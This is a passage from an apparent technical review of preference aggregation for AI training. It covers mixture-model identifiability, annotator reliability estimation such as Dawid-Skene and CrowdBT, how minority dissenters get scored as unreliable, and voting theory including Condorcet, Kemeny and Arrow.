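Generic identifiability is easier to achieve here too. Zhao and colleagues proved it for m alternatives, where m is at least six, and up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! means factorial). With ten alternatives, this allows up to 24 types, although exceptions exist when there are six or more types.

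These limits matter for published results. Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four types exceed the strict limit for five candidates and that their generic result doesn't cover five candidates either, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

People often rank only a few alternatives. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, found that two types of user are still identifiable if users rank their top three, or if the data include both top-two rankings and pairwise comparisons.

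### Groups that short rankings can't show

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations ranking four AI responses. In the first, half the users rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

| What researchers ask | A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C | A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Half choose each | Half choose each |
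| C or D? | Half choose each | Half choose each |
| A or B against C or D? | A and B always win | A and B always win |
| Rank A, B and one of the others | A first for half, B first for half, the other last | A first for half, B first for half, the other last |
| Rank C, D and one of the others | The other first, then C, D for half and D, C for half | The other first, then C, D for half and D, C for half |
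| C or D, among those who prefer A to B? | Everyone chooses C | Everyone chooses D |

Every ranking of two or three responses has the same probability in both populations. The populations differ in how a user's opinion of A and B relates to the same user's opinion of C and D. A ranking of all four responses would show this difference, as would linking each user's comparison of A and B to their comparison of C and D.

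Li and colleagues then tested how ranking length affects the search for groups. They generated artificial responses, each a list of numbers, and had each group rank them by a different number in the list. They trained a small language model to sort the rankings into groups. With three or four groups and only pairwise comparisons, the model did about as well as random guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons. It recovered the groups when it had longer rankings.

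The method sorted each ranking without linking it to others by the same user, which makes pairwise comparisons look especially weak. A single comparison has two possible results, and the method can assign only one group to each. If the groups are equally common and the pair itself gives no clue, accuracy can't exceed two thirds with three groups or half with four, even with perfect knowledge of each group's preferences. The model fell well short of those limits, so it had also failed to learn the groups' preferences. But the test doesn't show that pairwise comparisons would fail if each user had supplied many linked ones.

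*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) assumes that each user gives several comparisons and that users of the same type share a set of Bradley-Terry scores. Its method sorts each user into one type, then estimates each type's scores. It recovers accurate scores for most users but puts a few in the wrong type. When there are at least as many users as alternatives, the number of comparisons needed per user rises only slowly with the number of alternatives.

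MoPLEx is meant to solve the problem without linked answers. It lengthens each ranking by having a language model write extra responses, which it places below the ones that people ranked. In a check on one dataset, over 81% of the extra responses scored lower. Li and colleagues also prove that longer rankings can identify the groups, but the proof covers rankings in which any response could rank first, whereas MoPLEx always puts the new ones last. No user judged the new responses, so they can't add information about what users want.

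The method still performed much better than Bradley-Terry mixtures. When the groups were four grading criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, it assigned 71% of rankings to the right group, compared with about 27% for the Bradley-Terry methods. On pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, it assigned 57% correctly, compared with 18% to 20%. A single pairwise choice alone can't identify which of 12 equally common groups it came from more than 17% of the time, so the texts being compared probably contained clues about the profile. Using such clues could help in practice, but the 57% result isn't evidence that pairwise choices alone reveal the groups.

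### How many types?

The fit to the data never gets worse when a type is added, since the extra type can copy an existing one. Statisticians therefore test how well each model predicts answers that they held back, or penalize models for having more parameters. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of observations).

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers under the fitted model, and the best model is the one with the lowest BIC. For the 100 users, with each person's three comparisons linked, the BIC is 414 with one type, 158 with two and 171 with three, so choosing the lowest gives the correct number of types, two.

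If the same 300 comparisons are anonymous, the one-type model scores 417 and the two-type model scores 432, so the criterion picks the one-type model. The two-type model fits the pooled win rates slightly better, but not by enough to justify its three extra parameters. Someone with only the anonymous answers could follow good statistical practice and still fail to detect the group of 40.

With too few types, the model groups together people who want different things, and each type's scores become another consensus that may suit some of its members poorly. In Li and colleagues' test with 12 profiles, MoPLEx predicted 65% of choices correctly with four types, 70% with eight and 76% with 12. Sixteen types did no better than 12, and a plateau like this can indicate how many types to use.

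With too many types, the model may split one real group in two because of random differences in its members' answers. Each type also has fewer users for estimating its scores. Types that mostly agree are particularly hard to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which combines mixtures with Bradley-Terry scores, tested its method on simulated data with known types. The method usually recovered them but failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated.

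If users' preferences vary continuously, no number of types is correct. A larger sample will justify more types, because each added type approximates the variation a little better, but the boundaries between types will not correspond to real divisions among users. A shared-space model may describe these users better.

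## How are reliable users identified, and when is dissent mistaken for error?

Some users know more or pay more attention than others, and a ranking can improve if their answers count for more. But these users are hard to identify without an answer key. The usual methods give a user a high reliability score if their answers match the ranking inferred from everyone's answers. This works when a correct answer exists and most people have some idea of it. When users want different things, the same methods give low scores to people in the minority, however careful they are.

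### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method for identifying reliable users comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates even when the true answer is unknown.

Each observer j has a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities whose entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the chance that the observer gives answer k when the truth is t. The table can therefore describe particular habits, such as recording moderate cases as severe. The method commonly starts by treating each answer's share of the votes as the probability that it is true. It then uses expectation-maximization to alternate between two steps.

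1. **Estimate the truth.** For each case, the probability that the truth is t is proportional to πₜ × Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, observer j's answer), where πₜ is how common t is overall and Π means multiplying across observers.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Cⱼ(t, k) becomes the share of observer j's cases with truth t in which they answered k. Since the truth is uncertain, each case counts in proportion to the probability that its truth is t.

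Suppose two answers are equally common. An observer who is right 90% of the time answers A, and two who are each right 60% of the time answer B. The support for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the support for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A is true with probability 0.8. In the second step, the observer who answered A is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer for this case, and the other two with 0.2 each. These credits change the estimated error rates, which change the next estimate of the truth, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

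With two equally common answers, A and B, an observer with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time can outweigh five people who are right 60% of the time. Someone who is right half the time has no weight. Someone who is right 10% of the time has as much weight as someone who is right 90% of the time, but in the opposite direction, so their vote for B is strong evidence for A.

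The method assumes that, given the true answer, observers make mistakes independently of one another. If many of them share a misconception, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the few who know better look unreliable.

### Two kinds of unreliable comparison

Dawid and Skene's method treats every case separately. This wastes information when the cases are comparisons, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has also given evidence about how A compares with C. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced CrowdBT, which alternates between improving its estimates of the Bradley-Terry scores and of each user's η, the chance that the user reports a choice faithfully.

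Jin and colleagues' unequal-accuracy model, the Heterogeneous Thurstone Model, instead divides the noise in each user's perception by an accuracy parameter γ. The two models describe different kinds of error. When two alternatives are one point apart, a CrowdBT user with η = 0.9 and a Thurstone user with γ = 0.78 each pick the better one about 69% of the time. When the alternatives are five points apart, the Thurstone user is right 98% of the time and the CrowdBT user only 89%. The CrowdBT user behaves as if clicking at random on a fifth of the questions, including easy ones, while the Thurstone user perceives the alternatives less precisely but still gets easy questions right.

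Jin and colleagues add that their model extends naturally to rankings of more than two alternatives, whereas CrowdBT does not.

They fit the model by alternating gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the fit. All users start with γ = 1 and all alternatives start with the same score. With the logistic version of the model, let P be the probability that the model currently gives to the choice a user actually made. Each comparison then has these effects, up to a constant step size:

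- the chosen alternative's score rises by γ × (1 − P), and the rejected alternative's score falls by the same amount;
- the user's γ changes by (score of chosen − score of rejected) × (1 − P).

A surprising choice changes the numbers more than an expected one. Choices by users with a high γ change the scores most, and a user's γ rises when they pick the alternative that currently has the higher score. After each round, the algorithm shifts the scores so they add up to zero.

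When the accuracies are fixed, the scores have a single best fit, and when the scores are fixed, the accuracies do too, but there may not be a single best fit for both together. Jin and colleagues prove that if the method starts close enough to the true values, it converges quickly to them, up to an error that shrinks with more data.

### How much accuracy estimates help

In their simulations, Jin and colleagues gave 20 alternatives true scores between 0 and 1. Nine simulated users compared them, three with a higher accuracy and six with a lower one. The researchers measured success by the Kendall correlation, which equals 1 − 2 × swap distance / number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for the exact reverse. These are averages over 100 runs:

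| Accuracy of the 3 and the 6 users | Comparisons per user | Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT | Unequal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 10 and 0.25 | About 304 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| γ = 10 and 0.25 | About 76 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| γ = 2.5 for everyone | About 304 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| γ = 2.5 for everyone | About 76 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| γ = 10 and 0.25, a third of users reversed | About 304 | 0.614 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
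| γ = 5 and 0.25, a third of users reversed | About 76 | 0.305 | 0.712 | 0.709 |

With a typical gap between alternatives, a user with γ = 0.25 is right only about 52% of the time. When six of the nine users were this inaccurate, estimating each user's accuracy cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 11 of 190 to between 3 and 4. When all users were equally accurate, estimating accuracy made the ranking slightly worse because the extra parameters fitted noise. CrowdBT did nearly as well as the unequal-accuracy model throughout.

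In the last row, results also varied much more between runs. The standard deviation for the unequal-accuracy model was 0.380, compared with 0.051 when the same users were all honest. The larger figure is about what one would expect if 6 of the 100 runs had produced nearly the reverse of the true ranking.

Jin and colleagues also tested the methods on real people, asking 199 paid online workers which of two countries had more people. The 15 countries ranged from China to Vietnam, and each worker compared 16 of the 105 possible pairs. Bradley-Terry reached a correlation of 0.752, CrowdBT 0.771 and the unequal-accuracy model 0.790. That means they ordered 13, 12 and 11 pairs wrongly, so the unequal-accuracy model got two more pairs right than Bradley-Terry.

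The other test used an existing dataset in which 624 workers compared the reading difficulty of 490 English texts. The correlations were 0.347 for Bradley-Terry, 0.374 for CrowdBT and 0.376 for the unequal-accuracy model, each the best from several settings of a parameter that restrains extreme scores. Choosing the setting this way requires knowing the correct ranking. With heavier restraint, the advantage in the country test disappeared.

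In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) repeated the reading test on a slightly smaller version of the data and found the opposite order: CrowdBT scored 0.378 and the unequal-accuracy model 0.369. Their own method, which fits essentially the same model with a faster algorithm, scored 0.370. All three beat plain Bradley-Terry, which scored 0.341, so the evidence for estimating users' accuracy is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of estimating it.

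The gain depends on how bad the unreliable users are. Shejole and colleagues also used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy questions with known answers. Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best method ordered only 79.2% correctly. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, Bradley-Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimate accuracy held up best.

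Ranking countries by population suits these methods because the correct order can be looked up. Jin and colleagues chose it over ranking films for this reason, noting that film rankings depend on personal preference. A worker who puts Vietnam above India has made a mistake, so giving that worker less weight does not discount a valid preference. The majority can still be wrong, however. The 3,184 answers averaged about 30 per pair, enough to cancel most random slips, so the 11 remaining errors probably include misconceptions that many workers shared, along with a few near-ties such as Ethiopia and the Philippines.

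### Asking only the best users

If comparisons cost money, it can be cheaper to stop asking unreliable users than to give their answers less weight. *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin et al., 2021) assumes that user u orders any pair correctly with probability ½ + Δᵤ, where the accuracy margin Δᵤ is above zero for every user and at most ½.

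Their method inserts alternatives into a sorted list one at a time:

1. It compares the new alternative with those already in the list, asking randomly chosen active users about each pair until one side is clearly ahead or it reaches a limit.
2. Once the new alternative has a place that is very probably right, the method uses that place to mark each user's earlier answers as correct or wrong.
3. It puts an error margin around each user's share of correct answers and removes anyone whose highest plausible accuracy is below another user's lowest.

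The error margin is √(ln(2m/δ) / (2s)), where m is the number of active users, s is the fewest answers any of them gave, and δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake.

The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the user's margin. Suppose nine users have a margin of 0.05 and a tenth has a margin of 0.45. Querying them at random is like querying one user with the average margin, (9 × 0.05 + 0.45) / 10 = 0.09. The best user's margin is five times that, so random querying needs about 25 times as many comparisons as querying the best user alone, ignoring logarithmic factors.

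Nobody knows at the start who the best user is, and finding out takes extra comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of extra comparisons becomes negligible if there are far fewer users than the square root of the number of alternatives. With too many users, the method collects too little information about each one to remove anybody in time. In simulations with nine users, three of whom were more accurate than the rest in most settings, the method needed only slightly more comparisons than one that was given the best user from the start. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data.

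### Why a dissenter looks like a saboteur

All of these methods measure accuracy against a ranking built from the users' own answers. In the unequal-accuracy model, a sincere user with reversed preferences gets the same negative γ as a saboteur, and changing the sign of every score and every γ leaves the fit unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the users' comparisons overlap enough, the answers determine the scores and accuracies except for the zero point, the scale and this overall sign. Of these three, only the sign affects the order of the alternatives, because it determines which end of the ranking is the top.

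The starting values determine which users the algorithm treats as reliable. Jin and colleagues say that setting every γ to 1 implicitly assumes that most users are trustworthy. Because all scores start equal, every choice has a predicted probability of one half, and each comparison moves the scores by the same amount. After one round, an alternative's score is therefore proportional to its wins minus its losses, which gives the Borda order if everyone compared the same pairs. The algorithm then starts rating users by whether they agree with these scores.

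In the 60/40 example, A is ahead and C is behind after the first round. Every answer from the 60 users who rank A, B, C raises their γ, and every answer from the 40 who rank C, B, A lowers theirs. As their γ falls, the 40 have less influence on the scores, so the gap between A and C widens and their γ falls further. If negative values are allowed, their γ falls below zero and their answers count in reverse. Picking C over A then raises A's score, so the answers of all 100 users support the final ranking, even though 40 of them put A last.

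Now suppose the organizers recruit another 40 people who rank C, B, A, making 80 against the original 60. The same algorithm returns C, B, A and gives the 60 a negative accuracy, even though none of them has changed an answer or become less careful.

Hosseini and colleagues tested how the sign depends on the number of reliable experts, using simulated experts who compared sequences of actions. With three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, their method found the intended scores in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three reversed, it never did. In a larger test with ten experts, some of them answering at random, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and close to half the time when the numbers were equal. When the starting scores were large and random instead of equal, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs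 with three reliable experts and one reversed.

In this simulation, the researchers decided in advance which experts were reliable. With real preferences, there may be no fact about who is reliable. In that case, the same results would show only that the method finds the larger group and reports that group's preferences as the truth.

Few people want the exact reverse of what others want, but someone whose preferences are merely different can look like a person clicking at random. Suppose the common ranking is A, B, C, D, with equal gaps between the scores, and a user ranks B, D, A, C. This user agrees with the common ranking on three pairs and disagrees on three, and the score gaps add up to the same total in both groups. The best-fitting γ is therefore zero, the same as for someone answering at random, even if the user would give identical answers every time.

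### What elimination would do to the 40

Wu and colleagues did not test a divided population, and their guarantee excludes one because it requires every user to be right more often than not. The outcome in that case has to be deduced from the method's rules. Suppose the 60 and the 40 rank a long list of alternatives in opposite orders and always answer according to their own ranking.

At first, a randomly chosen user gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, so the list fills up in the majority's order. The method then marks the 60 users in the majority as right on every question and the 40 in the minority as wrong on every question. Once it has enough answers to start removing people, it removes all 40.

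This looks like a success by the method's own measures. The average margin rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so each further alternative needs about 1/25 as many comparisons. The remaining users agree completely, so their later answers contain no evidence that anyone ever disagreed.

Removing the 40 users does not change the order of the alternatives already in the list, because the other 60 had outvoted them in each of those contests. It can change later results, though. Suppose two new alternatives, E and F, are added. Of the 60, 35 prefer E and 25 prefer F, while all of the 40 prefer F. F wins 65 to 35 among all 100 users, but E wins 35 to 25 once the 40 are removed.

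Milder dissent can have the same effect. Suppose one user sincerely disagrees with the majority on a fifth of the pairs, and another always agrees with it but misclicks a tenth of the time. The method estimates their accuracies at 80% and 90%. With enough answers, it removes the first user, who made no mistakes, and keeps the second.

### Reliability scores in AI training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons used to train language models. The comparisons come from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found frequent disagreement. Each comparison has three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. An annotator's reliability is their chance of giving the correct answer, averaged over these three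 cases.

The researchers assume that every comparison has a true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. The method infers this preference and drops the comparison if the result is a tie. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Dropping ties is more drastic than this weighting, which leaves even an evenly divided comparison with half the maximum weight.

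Dropped ties rose from 12% of comparisons under ordinary vote counting to 29% in MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would have confused the model. But annotators may have had clear and opposite preferences on some of them, and the model learns nothing from either side when those comparisons are dropped.

Training on the filtered and weighted data generally improved results. In one test with MultiPref, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The benchmark measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. But it applies one standard to every answer, so it can't show whether people with minority preferences were better or worse off.

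The reliability scores were not always trustworthy. In MultiPref, most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the researchers found that those below 0.4 had mostly judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. The score for the third position, for example, may combine ratings from many people.

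Reliability is also hard to estimate from comparisons. *REALM* (2026) fine-tuned language models on answers from annotators of known expertise, and learned a score for each annotator without seeing any correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests. But on a task with only two options, an annotator whose true expertise was 0.9 received a score of 0.28. On tasks with more options, such annotators received scores between 0.81 and 0.99.

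A single reliability score also hides how an annotator's reliability varies by topic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, identifies this as a limitation of models that give each annotator one score for all contexts. A nurse, for example, may judge medical answers very well but computer code poorly.

### Questions with known answers

The oldest way to identify reliable users is to mix in questions whose answers are known. With ten such questions and a pass mark of nine correct, a user who picks between two answers at random passes about 1% of the time, while a careful user who gets 5% of questions wrong passes about 91% of the time.

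Known answers also determine whether a method returns a ranking or its reverse. According to Shejole and colleagues, CrowdBT needs known answers to set its initial estimates of users' reliability. If users who rank C, B, A do well on the questions with known answers, there is no reason to call those users unreliable.

Known-answer questions work only if both camps would accept the answers. An arithmetic question or an obviously broken response is suitable, because someone's politics or taste shouldn't affect the answer. If the organizers include "A is better than C" as a known answer in the 60/40 example, the test excludes the 40 before anyone counts the votes. Questions about whether a response is too blunt, or a joke too rude, can also exclude people for their preferences, but less visibly. Known-answer questions also detect only the failings they cover, and a person may pass easy ones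 while paying little attention to long, difficult responses.

### Repeated questions

Repeating a question helps separate lasting preferences from chance and doesn't require an answer key. It can also expose careless habits, such as always clicking the response on the left. A user who does this will contradict themselves every time a repeated question swaps the two responses' sides.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing data for accidental repeats. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and in 20% of these pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful various requests were, the figure was 36%, although the matched requests were less similar.

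The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as involving content on which people had no real preference, and 14 as involving judgments made up on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, these figures don't show how common either kind is among all ratings.

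Filtering out inconsistent people can change the collective judgment. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether the request was harmful. The rating scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter would favor strict annotators even though they were no more careful than others. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

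A careful annotator can give inconsistent answers. Someone who finds two responses equally good may read both closely and still choose a different one each time. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a valid answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while answering different questions, and the remedy is then to rewrite the instructions.

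### Looking at whether dissenters agree with each other

Another check, which needs no extra questions, is to measure how often users with low reliability scores agree with one another. People who make random mistakes have no reason to make the same ones, so two users who answer by coin toss agree on about half of their comparisons, whereas any two of the 40 agree on all of theirs. If low-scoring users agree far more than their scores would predict, the assumption of independent mistakes has failed, and a second set of preferences is one likely explanation.

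The checks are most informative together. The table shows what each would be expected to find, if the sides on which alternatives appear are random:

| User | Fitted γ | Repeats own answers | Agrees with similar users | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the common ranking | High | Almost always | Almost always | Passes |
| Careful, has the reverse ranking | Negative, or zero if γ can't be negative | Almost always | Almost always | Passes |
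| Careful, has an unrelated ranking | Near zero | Almost always | Almost always, if there are any | Passes |
| Clicks at random | Near zero | Half the time | Half the time | Fails |
| Always clicks the left side | Near zero | Never, if the sides are swapped | Half the time, unless the layouts match | Fails |
| Reverses the truth on purpose | Negative | Almost always | Almost always | Fails, unless they spot the test |

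The γ column alone can't distinguish sincere dissenters from saboteurs, or users with unusual tastes from those who click at random. Repeated questions identify the random clickers, and factual questions identify saboteurs who don't realize they are being tested. People who deliberately misreport only on questions that matter to them would pass every check.

### Estimating reliability within types

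A statistical model can also allow for both kinds of difference at once. It combines a mixture of types with unequal accuracy, so that user i of type h picks A over B with probability

σ(γᵢ × (uₕ(A) − uₕ(B))), with γᵢ at least zero.

The model measures each user's accuracy, γ, only against the scores of that user's own type. In the 60/40 example, it finds two types and assigns all 100 users a high accuracy. A user who answers at random fits neither type and gets a γ near zero. The model must exclude negative values of γ, because otherwise a single type with both positive and negative accuracies would fit the data equally well.

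Such a model needs many answers linked to each user, since it must estimate both the user's type and accuracy. It can also misclassify users who take the same shortcut as a group with a common preference. If 20 annotators always pick the longer response without reading either, their answers are consistent and agree with one another, so statistically they look like a type. Factual questions in which the longer response contains an obvious error could expose them.

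The closest experimental evidence comes from *PrefMoE* (2026), which compared ways of learning from annotators on simulated movement tasks while spreading the same number of comparisons over more and more annotators. A method that filters out mislabeled comparisons got notably worse as the pool grew, because the added disagreement came from different preferences rather than corrupted labels. The paper's own method, which divides the work among several reward models, performed about equally well throughout. However, these reward models don't correspond to particular people, so the method does not measure anyone's reliability.

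In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer chooses whose judgment should count instead of inferring it from agreement. The developer decides what kinds of people should make up a jury, and a model predicts how each juror would judge a given case. A minority then has as much influence as the developer gives it, and others can see and dispute that choice. The predictions still depend on each person's past answers, so the developer still needs factual or repeated questions to find careless annotators.

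## When does a majority ranking speak for the population?

The reliability methods above treat agreement with the majority as a sign of accuracy, and under some conditions this is justified. In the setting of Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number n of users each pick the correct one of two answers with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

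where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k users out of n. As the group grows, this probability approaches 1 only if p is above one half. If p is below one half, it approaches 0.

| Users | Majority is right if p = 60% | Majority is right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

The users' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all 101 users copy their answer from one website that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

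When tastes differ, there is no correct answer. If 60% of a large population prefer A to B, a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen people has a 98% chance of picking A, but this only identifies the option that more people prefer.

### From answers to rankings

The Mallows model extends this reasoning to rankings. It assumes one central ranking c, from which users depart by mistake. A user reports the ranking r with probability

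φ^(swap distance between r and c) / Z,

where φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Near 0, almost everyone reports the central ranking, and at 1, every ranking is equally likely. Condorcet's error model from the first section is the same model with φ = (1 − p) / p, so 60% accuracy on each pair gives φ = 2/3.

For n independent users, the joint probability of their rankings is φ^(total swap distance) / Zⁿ. Because φ is below 1 and Z is the same for every central ranking, this probability is highest when the central ranking is the Kemeny ranking, the one with the smallest total swap distance to the users' rankings. This holds for any φ below 1, so finding the most likely central ranking doesn't require knowing how noisy the users are.

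A majority ranking doesn't speak for the population when people's rankings cluster around two different centers. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, generated 55% of their rankings around one center and 45% around its exact reverse. The Kemeny rule returned the larger group's central ranking when both groups were equally noisy, but the smaller group's when that group was much less noisy.

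A majority ranking can represent the smaller of two groups if that group's members answer more consistently than the larger group's. Suppose 55% of users choose A over B 60% of the time, and the other 45% choose B over A 95% of the time. The pooled win rate of A is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 35%, so B wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Even if nobody makes mistakes, majority preferences can form a cycle instead of a ranking. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some comparable defect. With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

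- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a transitive ranking whatever rankings users submit. Voting on each pair separately fails this condition because of cycles.
- Pareto efficiency: if every user ranks A above B, so does the result. A rule that always returned alphabetical order would fail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how users order A and B, and not on what they think of C.
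- Non-dictatorship: there is no user whose ranking always prevails, whatever everyone else submits.

Borda fails the independence condition. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, it put B above A by 109 points to 101. If every voter moved C to the bottom, A would lead B by 122 points to 121, even though no voter had changed their order of A and B.

Kemeny fails the same condition when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which overrides the 55% who prefer C to A. If everyone moved B to the bottom, C would rise above A, even though no one had changed their preference between the two.

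Arrow's proof relies on the pattern behind Condorcet cycles. Call a group decisive if the result always follows its members when they agree about a pair. By Pareto efficiency, the whole population is decisive. Now divide a decisive group into two parts. The first ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so B is above C in the result. There are two possibilities for A:

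1. A is above C. Only the first part wanted this, so it has prevailed against everyone else.
2. C is above A, which puts B above A as well. Only the second part wanted B above A, so it has prevailed against everyone else.

Independence implies that the same part would prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third alternative. A further step extends this to all pairs, so one of the two parts is decisive on its own. Repeatedly dividing the decisive part eventually leaves a single decisive user, who is a dictator.

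The theorem does not apply if preferences are limited to certain patterns. Duncan Black showed that majority preferences never form a cycle when the alternatives can be placed on a line, such as left to right in politics, and each user likes alternatives less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. The 60/40 example fits this pattern, with A and C at the ends and B in the middle. Voting on each pair then gives a transitive ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, but none of the conditions protects a large minority, so the 40 users still get the reverse of the ranking they want.

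### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles become almost certain in some settings. If the number of annotators is fixed at three or more, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as each annotator ranks more responses. This does not mean that recruiting more annotators creates cycles.

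The proof covers two models of how annotators choose their rankings. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. The Luce model, which uses the same formula as Plackett-Luce, allows some responses to be stronger than others within fixed limits.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture, three annotators who rank three responses produce a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. If they rank 300 responses, these can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of these groups has a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%. The overall chance is higher still, because other groups of three can also form cycles.

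Real elections look very different. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how often one candidate would beat every other head-to-head:

| Data | Number of votes held | Average alternatives | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
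| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 73.6% |

*These averages cover only the polls with a Condorcet winner.

Many American elections use a ranked-choice method that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. This method also almost always elects the Condorcet winner, according to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023). Where there was no Condorcet winner, some of the margins were tiny. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15, out of roughly 10,000 voters. Kemeny's method would break this cycle by overriding the 15-vote majority.

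A Condorcet winner does not rule out a cycle among the other candidates, so the table may not show some cycles. But this does not explain the gap, because Liu and colleagues also proved that a Condorcet winner becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of responses being ranked grows. The main difference is the number of voters relative to alternatives. Andrew Myers, who runs the internet polling service in the table, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes but only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

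Cycles also appear in other data with few voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of AI models, such as accuracy and running time, as voters that rank the models. Using three measures at a time, it found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in a test of general knowledge. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of all elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did. Another 28% of the city elections had a city that tied at least one contest and lost none. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

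The second difference is that under the Luce model, cycles come only from the chance involved in sampling annotators. The full population's win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they contain no cycle. If A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then 62.5% of the population prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 71% prefer A to C. A panel of three annotators would produce a cycle 3.9% of the time, while a very large panel almost never would.

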